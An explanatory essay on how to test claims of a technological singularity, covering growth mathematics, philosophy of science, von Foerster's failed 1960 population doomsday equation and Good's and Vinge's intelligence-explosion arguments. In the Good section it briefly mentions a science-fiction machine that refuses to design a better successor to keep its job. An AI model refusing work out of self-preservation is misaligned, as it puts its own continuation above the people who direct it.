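# Claims of a Post-Singularity Regime and How to Evaluate Them

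## What these claims say and what a test of them requires

To claim a new regime is to claim that, past some point, the old regularities stop holding and different ones replace them. Physicists, economists, engineers and novelists have made such claims about population, economic growth, machine intelligence and the fate of the universe. The best-known version is the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. The idea has circulated since the 1950s, and in 2026 some people who run AI companies announced that the singularity had begun.

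In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a point past which people must discard their models and "a new reality rules". This claim asserts both that the old models stop working and that different rules take over. Anyone with an old model and some data can check the first assertion, but checking the second requires someone to state the different rules. Writers on the singularity have said much more about the breakdown than about what follows it.

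Economic history arguably contains two changes of regime already, so the general idea is not absurd. The economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few exponential growth modes. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) reports that, in Hanson's fit, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, and that each changeover took less time than one doubling under the old mode. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated the growth of farming societies would have been badly wrong about 1950. A new claim still needs evidence that the current regime will change.

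### Four senses of "singularity"

Much of the difficulty in testing these claims comes from the ambiguity of the term "technological singularity". Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. Four senses cover them well enough to work out what would count as evidence.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) applies this meaning directly, defining a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Sandberg found few writers, if any, who think infinite progress plausible, and complained that the word's mathematical associations lead people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

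Runaway machine intelligence is a different idea and doesn't require anything to become infinite. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity".

In the sense Vinge made famous, the singularity is a prediction horizon, a limit on what people can foresee. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates it with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move would have to play at its level. By the same reasoning, nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent.

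In the widest sense, a post-singularity regime is a transformed society or universe. In some versions, posthumans or machines succeed humanity, and in others, people and technology fuse into a global superorganism. In the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, a collapsing universe reaches an infinite information state.

Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another. Data on past technological or economic growth can support or undermine a claim of continuing acceleration, but Sandberg thinks it probably can't do either for an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to grow out of a process already under way. The strong forms of these claims can even contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast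 is incompatible with a prediction horizon, beyond which such forecasts are impossible, and with an intelligence explosion, which should by then have made progress much faster than the trend.

In one usage on Sandberg's list, the singularity is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. D. J. LePoire fitted such a curve to the history of physics and found its centre in 1925, so in this sense the singularity in physics happened about a century ago.

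### How growth reaches infinity

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period of time. A computing speed that doubles every two years is 1,024 times its starting value after twenty years. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth in which the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The quantity at time t is then proportional to 1/(T − t), or a power of it, where T is the date of the finite-time singularity, or blow-up.

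Chalmers credits the standard example to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, and quotes a compressed version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Now give the job to AI systems of human ability that run on those same computers. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is

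2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 4 years.

Each term covers half the remaining distance to 4, so the sum never exceeds 4, however many doublings it includes. At each doubling, the speed relative to the start equals 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. It is 2 at year two, 4 at year three, and 8 at year three and a half. This formula describes a hyperbola that goes to infinity as t approaches year four.

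Shrinking doubling times do not by themselves make a quantity reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose the nth doubling takes 2/n years, so that the doublings take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5 years, and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no blow-up date. The table gives the year in which each doubling is complete.

| Doubling | Multiple of starting value | Exponential | Super-exponential, no blow-up | Hyperbolic |
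|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3rd | 8 | 6 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
| 5th | 32 | 10 | 4.57 | 3.875 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 20 | 5.86 | 3.996 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | never | 4 |

An observer who had seen only the first two doublings could not tell the last two columns apart, and even at the third doubling they differ by just two months. Sandberg shows that small changes to a growth equation can determine whether it produces an infinity. If knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to X raised to some power, a power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1 makes X infinite at a finite date. A rate of X(1 + log X) produces extremely fast growth that stays finite at every date, but squaring the logarithm brings back the infinity. Whether a forecast contains an infinity can therefore depend on a feature of the equation that observers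 cannot determine from a short or noisy record.

Solomonoff's own version used differential equations rather than a series. In Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, C is the effective size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with a starting value of 1. Computing power per dollar is x, and R is the rate of spending on AI. The community grows by what the money buys, dC/dt = Rx. The efficiency of computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers, d(ln x)/dt = AC, with A set so that a community of fixed size would double x every four years. Together the equations give

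dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

The squared term makes the model reach infinity in finite time for any positive level of spending. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if a year's spending, at the starting price, bought machine capacity equal to the whole human community. It would take 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth.

The four-year figure in the simple series also depends on the AI designers speeding up only after each doubling finishes. If they speed up continuously and the other assumptions stay the same, the blow-up comes after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9.

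A blow-up date, when a growth model reaches infinity, is best read as a date by which the trend must have broken, not as a forecast of an actual infinity. It leaves open how long before then the trend breaks and what the world looks like afterwards. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point, and he settled for a hundredfold growth of the scientific community over 11 years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict sense. Sandberg compares the situation with theories of gravity, where infinities mark the limits of a theory that physicists still use elsewhere.

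The shape of a growth curve also depends on the units. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale. The hyperbola in the example also becomes a straight line, falling to zero at year four, if one plots the time a computer needs for a fixed task instead of its speed. This hardly matters for computing speed, which has natural units, but intelligence has no agreed scale, so a claim that it will "explode" has little content until someone picks one.

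### Popper, Lakatos and Laudan

The usual starting point for judging such claims is the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion of falsifiability, which holds that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Popper gave little credit for evidence that merely fits a theory. He thought support comes from a risky prediction, one stated in advance that would probably fail if the theory were false. His model was the test of Einstein's theory of gravity during the solar eclipse of 1919. The theory implied that starlight passing near the Sun would bend by a definite amount, about twice what Newton's physics suggested, and the astronomers who measured it could easily have found a different amount.

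Most people who now work on the demarcation problem agree that falsifiability fails as a definition of science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. The standard counterexample, given in a commentary from WOSU Public Media (2017), is that astrology and homeopathy both make falsifiable predictions. The requirement is easy to meet, and even a prophecy that the world will end on a particular day meets it. It is still useful, because a claim that fails to meet it can't be checked.

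Popper had a second argument that bears more directly on singularities. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development that let people predict its course. His argument, which the blog ayjay quotes in full, starts from the premise that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. The crucial step is that people cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how their knowledge will grow, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Popper concluded that people cannot predict the future course of history, and that no theory of history can do for society what theoretical physics does for matter.

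Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* applies this criticism to forecasters of the singularity. Perone objects to predictions about AI only when people present them as science. In a comment under the essay, a former analyst at the technology research firm Gartner agreed that futurology is not science. But the analyst added that, according to audits, a team of five security researchers at the firm had been right about 82 per cent of the time, which suggested that some technological trends are predictable.

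Popper's argument seems strongest against predictions of what people will discover and weaker against predictions of how fast something will improve. According to Walsh, Moore's law has predicted with reasonable accuracy since 1975 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Nobody needed to know the future designs to use it. Popper answered such cases by distinguishing laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that sustain them. Solomonoff conceded much the same point about computing costs. He thought known technologies could keep costs falling for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". This is a particular problem for forecasts of a new regime, because forecasters typically use a trend to set the date and then claim that trends stop being a guide.

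The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Popper made theories too easy to reject. Scientists do not drop a good theory at the first failed prediction, and they are often right not to. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted position. When Mercury strayed, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has a core of ideas that its supporters protect and auxiliary assumptions that they revise when something goes wrong. It is progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if its supporters only revise it to fit failures that have already happened.

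This matters most when forecasters postpone a date. Moving a forecast from one decade to the next is a patch to the theory, and whether it is acceptable depends on what else the forecaster changed and whether the revised theory predicts anything new. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, partly by extrapolating hardware trends. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked the page with this prediction as obsolete and endorsed neither the date nor the argument. By Lakatos's standard, withdrawing both is better than keeping the argument and moving the date.

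In a 1983 paper, the American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that the search for a single criterion dividing science from everything else had failed, and that "pseudo-science" was a term of abuse that philosophers should drop. Blunt's *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* lists Popper's falsifiability and Lakatos's progressiveness among the attempts at such a criterion. Philosophers have since reopened the problem. In *Science and Pseudo-Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson describes some who hope to clarify the concept without a necessary and sufficient definition, and concludes that there is much more agreement about particular cases than about general criteria. This suggests evaluating claims of a new regime by asking several questions of each case, letting no single answer decide, and comparing cases with one another instead of sorting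 them into two categories.

### The charge that nothing could refute a singularity

In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the essayist Freddie deBoer makes the Popperian complaint that nobody can declare a prediction of runaway AI incorrect, because nobody has established criteria for deciding when runaway AI has begun: "That which is not definable cannot be falsifiable." DeBoer adds that the vagueness suits journalists seeking readers, researchers seeking grants and companies seeking a higher share price.

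The complaint is fair against some versions. If the future beyond the horizon is absolutely unpredictable, no event beyond it could contradict the claim, and only the claim that the horizon will arrive by a certain date can be tested. Amnon Eden (2016), a computer scientist sympathetic to the idea, recalls in *The Singularity Controversy* that by 2009 accounts of the singularity disagreed about its causes, its timescale, and whether it was an event or a period, which cast doubt on whether the idea was coherent. Eden came to think that the careful accounts share three elements (acceleration, a discontinuity in history and superintelligence) and that critics too often attack the plots of films. These elements make the idea less vague, but an "event horizon" in history is still not defined precisely enough to measure.

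Defenders reply that a speculative idea can be useful before anyone can test it. People speculated about atoms for more than two thousand years before physicists could count them. Chalmers argues that setting out a speculative thesis as premises and a conclusion lets opponents see exactly what they must deny. He does this for the intelligence explosion in three steps: there will be human-level AI, then AI above human level, then AI far above it, all "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. He does not count everything that would stop a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the argument almost trivially true. A test needs this kind of list of exceptions, fixed in advance. His timeframes are less helpful. He defines "before long" as within centuries, which is cautious but means that none of his readers will live to see the prediction fail.

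Sandberg makes a similar case for mathematical models. He argues that we should not take them too literally, but that building them forces modelers to state their assumptions, and that seeing how changing an assumption changes the outcome may matter more than the prediction itself.

These replies give more reason to work on an idea than to believe it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) examines the claim that machine intelligence will sustain exponential or hyperbolic growth until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He argues that this is unlikely on its face, so its advocates need correspondingly strong evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible would not be enough. One can dispute how low Thorstad's starting probability should be, particularly as AI systems improve, and still accept that the burden of proof falls on whoever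 asserts the new regime.

### Seven questions

The following questions draw on these standards and apply to any claim of a new regime, whether its subject is population, AI or physics.

1. **Do the authors define their terms operationally?** An operational definition states what to measure, so that two observers would agree whether the thing has happened. Hutter shows how hard this can be. If every mind inside a computer speeds up equally, the minds themselves may notice nothing, while people outside may see only incomprehensible activity that looks like noise. Hutter then asks whether an intelligence explosion that neither group experiences has happened at all.

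2. **Can an outsider check each step of the mechanism separately?** Solomonoff's equations assume that computing improves in proportion to the number of researchers, and history offers a check on that step alone. Thorstad cites an economic review which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while vast increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. On Solomonoff's assumption, so much extra research should have shortened the doubling time dramatically. It stayed roughly where it was.

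3. **Is there a quantity, a threshold and a date?** Solomonoff supplied a quantity (the effective size of the computer science community), a threshold (a hundredfold increase) and an interval of about 11 years. But the clock starts only when machines match the human community, and that depended on an earlier breakthrough in the general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff thought might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. The interval is sharp and the calendar date is not.

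4. **What would count against it?** The authors should answer before the results come in and should list any excuses they intend to allow.

5. **Which rival account predicts something different?** A discriminating test is an observation on which two theories disagree. Rapid early growth is a poor one, since an S-shaped curve also begins with near-exponential growth. The arrival of superintelligence would not settle everything either. Eden describes the physicist Eric Chaisson as accepting both acceleration and superintelligence while denying that the result would be a break in history any more important than earlier evolutionary steps.

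6. **Did the authors fix the inputs in advance, and did they vary them?** Solomonoff tried three levels of spending and reported all three dates. At the other extreme, Sandberg describes an equation by Gerald S. Hawkins for the dates of fundamental shifts in human thought, which converges on 2053 and rests on five data points. With so few points, a different choice of historical milestones could easily have produced a different year.

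7. **Did anyone score the record?** People remember striking successes and forget the rest, so a fair assessment needs the whole list of predictions and a rule for marking them.

The Brier score is a common rule for scoring forecasts stated as probabilities. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. The forecast p is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is (p − o)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question gets 0.25.

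Suppose three people forecast the same four technological milestones, and two of the four happen on time. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone happened on time and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The first person gave every milestone a probability of 90 per cent. The two successes score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the two failures score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each, for an average of 0.41. The second person answered 50 per cent four times and averaged 0.25. The third gave 80 per cent to the two milestones that happened and 20 per cent to the two that did not, and averaged 0.04. The first person can truthfully claim two successful predictions, but still scored worse than the second, who claimed no knowledge.

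A hit rate alone, such as the Gartner analyst's 82 per cent, could reflect real foresight or a habit of predicting what everybody expected. To tell which, one would need the probability assigned to each prediction and the score of a simple baseline on the same questions, such as assuming that last year's trend continues.

If somebody gives the singularity a 10 per cent chance by 2030 and it arrives by then, the forecast's Brier score is 0.81, but one result is not enough to tell a poor forecaster from an unlucky one. Forecasters who want others to check them have to commit to enough intermediate milestones for their scores to be averaged. Such a record could also be used to estimate the prediction horizon. If change is outrunning human foresight, good forecasters' scores on questions of a fixed type, each asked a year ahead, should get worse as the horizon approaches.

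## The 1960 equation that dated infinite population to November 2026

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the human population would go to infinity on or about that day if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Few claims of a new regime are so easy to check, because this one has a quantity, an equation and a date that has now passed.

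Earlier warnings about population mostly followed the economist Thomas Malthus, who expected famine, disease or war to hold numbers down. Von Foerster and his students thought technology would keep overcoming these checks, so people would run out of room before food. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

### How the equation works

The derivation starts from the simplest model of a population, in which the growth rate a (births minus deaths, per head) is constant. The population N then grows exponentially, according to dN/dt = aN. For most species, biologists assume that a falls as the population grows, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. This produces an S-shaped growth curve, like that of fruit flies in a milk bottle.

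Von Foerster and his students proposed that people are the opposite case. People communicate, so they can form coalitions, and in the limit the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population can then protect itself better against hazards and improve its living conditions, so a rises with N:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

If k equals 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population, and the number of people added each year is proportional to its square. The solution is hyperbolic growth, with the blow-up at date t₀:

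N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

To find the three constants, the authors gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve by least squares, the standard method of making the squared errors as small as possible. They got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7 per cent. Because k came out so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left until t₀. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, this meant doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

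The paper gives t₀ an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, or from spring 2021 to spring 2032. Von Foerster chose the exact day for show. The New York Times reported in 1960 that he had looked near the centre of the range and found a convenient Friday the thirteenth, according to a *Science* news story reprinted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The day was also his birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek's Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

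The authors' more serious argument for trusting the extrapolation was that it extended the curve only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That is true of the time axis, but the formula has the population growing about 29-fold between the year 0 and 1960, and then without limit in the remaining 67 years. They also drew their graph with a logarithmic scale for the years left until doomsday. On that scale the points lie close to a straight line, and the stretch from 1960 to doomsday is infinitely long.

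### The formula against the count

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates from the 2024 revision of *World Population Prospects*. The growth columns give the average annual rate over the preceding ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth in formula | Growth in UN estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
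| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

For three decades the formula underestimated the population, but stayed within about 12 per cent of the real figure. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the population was still higher than the equation predicted. The two curves crossed at about that time, according to the UN's present figures. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual population.

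Early critics had expected the forecast to fail much sooner. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Dorn was wrong about how soon it would fail. A bibliography by Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a 1975 article called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and a 1987 article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

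In the growth columns, the formula's rate rises every decade, while the real rate fell in every decade after the 1960s. Anyone who compared the two rates could have seen the equation failing in the 1980s. The failure appeared later in the totals because the real population started above the formula's curve and took years to fall below it.

A simple baseline, constant exponential growth, also predicts population better than the hyperbola. If population had kept growing after 1960 at its average rate for the 1950s, about 1.9 per cent a year on the UN's present figures, it would have reached 5.3 billion in 1990 and 9.4 billion in 2020. The first figure is almost exactly right and the second is about 20 per cent too high. A forecaster in 1960 would have had rougher data, so the comparison slightly favours the baseline. Still, the thirty years in which the hyperbola was accurate were not much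 evidence for hyperbolic growth, since exponential growth fitted them at least as well.

The formula's estimate is far too high even allowing for its error bound. If t₀ moves to the late end of its range, in spring 2032, and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives 33 billion people for November 2026. The actual figure is around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

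### Why it failed

The world's population fell behind the equation's hyperbola because people had fewer children. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and that annual births have fallen from 32 per thousand people to 16. The population doubled from 2 to 4 billion in the 48 years to 1974, then from 4 to 8 billion in the 48 years to 2022. On the hyperbola, the second doubling should have taken about 27 years.

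The equation's weakness is that it combines births and deaths in the single rate a. Cooperation is supposed to raise growth mainly by reducing deaths, because a larger and better organised species protects itself better against hunger and disease. But death rates can't fall below zero, and once they reach it, only more births can raise the growth rate. With 32 births per thousand people and no deaths at all, a population would grow by 3.2 per cent a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 1996. To stay on the curve, people would have had to stop dying by then and have children at an ever higher rate afterwards. Demographers similarly objected at the time that the population could not double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, a limit the formula breaks in 2025.

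Demographers usually call what happened instead the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, birth rates follow some decades later, and the population grows unusually fast in between. Much of the world was in that interval in 1960. The economist Javier Birchenall wrote in *Science* in October 2026 that the failure was a cautionary tale about "the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances", which are probably best understood as this period of fast growth.

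One reader offered a better account within weeks of publication. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) describes a letter of November 1960, found in von Foerster's papers, from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia. She wrote that women would soon solve overpopulation if they could have only the children they wanted, but that the law and unreliable contraception denied them that choice. Her letter implied that population growth would slow as women gained control over pregnancy, rather than keep speeding up as the equation predicted. The evidence since then favours her account, though better schooling, paid work for women and the survival of more children also contributed to the slowdown.

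### A forecast or a warning?

Several of the retrospectives treat the paper as a forecast that failed. Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, objected. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) writes that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster did not believe doomsday would come in 2026. Rocha reads the paper as a call to act on population growth and as a lesson in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The lesson is that past data will fail to predict a complex system that adapts.

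Much of the text supports this reading. The subtitle makes the claim conditional on the population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". The last part of the paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. By the paper's calculation, it would have to cut the birth rate by about half and the average family to a little over two children. This is very nearly what happened, although mostly without any central mechanism. Cohen's complaint in Newsweek that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children" is therefore right about the equation but unfair to the paper. Time magazine had already reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to illustrate a danger, so this reading is not a late excuse.

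Other passages don't fit this reading. Von Foerster and his coauthors wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and boasted that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, as it had for a hundred. Nothing in the paper warns that induction from past data fails. They may have been joking, but MacEachern describes an author who never broke character and wrote an angry rebuttal to one letter before learning that the letter was a joke. MacEachern does not think the archive settles what von Foerster intended.

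It seems fair to conclude that von Foerster did not expect infinite crowding, but that the paper still contains a real prediction. The conditional statement about 2026 can't be refuted because it follows by arithmetic from the fitted curve, but the proposed law can be tested. It implies that a larger population with better communications grows faster. Since 1960 the population has nearly tripled and communications have improved beyond anything available then, yet the growth rate has roughly halved. This refutes the proposed mechanism, although Rocha's reading still defends von Foerster's judgement.

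### Kremer and Roodman

Researchers kept using the idea of growth that feeds on itself after the failure. *Binary Population Growth Processes*, published by the physicist Fowler in 1983, again described population growth as depending on the square of the existing population. *Population Growth and Technological Change*, published by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, gave the pattern a proper economic mechanism.

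Kremer's model has two links. The first runs from people to ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so the level of technology A improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population:

(dA/dt)/A = gN

The second link runs from ideas to people. With a fixed amount of land, output is AN^α, where α is less than 1, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that the population grows until output per person is back at subsistence level. Better technology then leads to more people rather than richer ones, and the two links together give

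(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1 − α)

This is von Foerster's law with k equal to 1. Kremer tested it on population estimates reaching back a million years and found that each extra billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher. Von Foerster's constants imply an increase of about 0.53 percentage points.

Kremer also had evidence independent of curve fitting. About 12,000 years ago, melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out. This comparison tests the link from people to ideas by itself, which von Foerster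 never attempted. But it has only five cases, and the regions differed in ways other than size, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

Kremer wrote after the slowdown had begun and did not predict an infinite population. In the fuller version of the model, population growth falls once incomes are high enough. New ideas then stop leading to more people, because prosperous families don't turn extra income into extra children. In principle, machine researchers could take the place of those extra people. In Solomonoff's equations, money buys such researchers, so more output can again mean more minds working on new ideas.

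World output might therefore keep accelerating even though population no longer does. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, back to 10,000 BC. He improved on the earlier fits by adding random shocks to the economy, good and bad, at every step. Their effects last, so the model produces a distribution of paths instead of a single curve. The median path reaches infinity in 2047, so half of the probability lies on later dates or on no explosion at all.

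Roodman saw the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and does not settle into steady growth. He did not take it literally. When he added natural resources that production can use up to his model, the simulated economy could collapse as well as explode.

Nobody can test the 2047 date yet, but the growth rate can be checked earlier, as it could for population. If growth is hyperbolic, the rate must rise as the economy gets larger. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 and has mostly grown by between 3 and 4 per cent since. Random shocks, which Roodman's model allows for, can explain a slow decade or two, but half a century without acceleration looks more like the population record after 1970 than the approach to a singularity. A sustained rise in world growth to well above 5 per cent would be evidence for the hyperbolic pattern.

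### The limits of curve fitting

Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years measured how well the data fixed the constants, assuming the equation was right. It left out the chance that the equation would stop holding, which was nearly all the risk. Roodman was more careful and included random shocks in his probabilities, but he too assumed that one law governs the whole period from the first farmers to the date of the explosion. A good fit over two thousand years shows that the conditions behind the growth lasted that long. A forecaster has to know what those conditions are to judge whether they will last another fifty years.

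Past population data often can't identify which curve growth is following. In *Footprints to singularity*, Bystroff fitted population in the second millennium up to 1970 with a hyper-exponential equation, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This curve also rises steeply but stays finite at every date, so it fits much the same history without implying a doomsday. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) describe 12,000 years of population with one equation that has exponential growth, the S-shaped curve and von Foerster's hyperbola as limiting cases. An equation this flexible can describe both the acceleration and the slowdown once they have happened, but a reader in 1960 would have found it hard to know which limiting case came next.

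Bystroff went on to make a risky prediction. His 2021 paper treats humanity as a species near the limit of what the planet can support and predicts that population will peak within ten years. The best current estimates Hart cites put the peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century. Population counts in the 2030s should show which prediction is closer.

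## Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity

Von Foerster and Roodman extrapolated from historical data. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) uses almost no data and argues from a definition instead. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

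Good made the argument in two sentences. Written out in full, it needs several premises that he left unstated:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. (Empirical.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (True by the ordinary meaning of the words.)
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore far better than people at designing machines. (Follows from the definition.)
4. A far better designer can make a more intelligent machine than any that people can make. (Empirical.)
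5. Each new machine can repeat this step, and the gains do not shrink too quickly. (Empirical.)
6. The machines have the resources to repeat it, and they or their owners choose to. (Empirical.)

Conclusion: there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition guarantees only that the machine is a better designer than any person. Better design might not lead to much more intelligence, because something other than a shortage of good designers might be holding progress back, such as slow experiments or a lack of chips. So the intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow might not happen.

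The first premise also relies on an unstated jump from human-level machines to far better ones. Good recalls that B. V. Bowden argued on British television in 1962 that nobody would bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that if people could build such a machine at all, it was "fairly probable" that one built at double the cost would be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for the figure of two. He was more careful about whether machines would want to improve. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because the first machine would lose its job. Good thought it could still transform itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

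Good judged it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which was wrong. He was also sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but the Cray-1, one of the fastest machines of that time, ran at 80 million. His argument for an intelligence explosion has no premise about the rate of progress, so it could not have helped him predict the date. He was much more accurate about the method. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement and handle language well, which fairly describes today's leading systems.

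### Vinge's additions

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA sponsored. He took over Good's runaway and added more ways to start it, a range of dates and a claim about the limits of prediction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving at its steady historical rate. (Empirical.)
2. With enough hardware, people will create greater-than-human intelligence by at least one of four routes. (Empirical.)
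3. Competition will make somebody do it, even if every government fears the result. (Empirical.)
4. Greater-than-human intelligence will speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence. (Empirical.)
5. People cannot model a world that minds far above their own control. (Partly a matter of definition, partly empirical.)

Conclusion: between 2005 and 2030 the world will pass a point beyond which existing models fail.

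The four routes are superhuman computers, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident. But he said the first three depend largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware progress could block all three. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. But so far AI software has advanced very quickly, while brain implants remain mostly experimental medical devices.

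It is also unclear when amplified intelligence would count as superhuman. Vinge remarked in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test, which by that measure would already make the combination superhuman.

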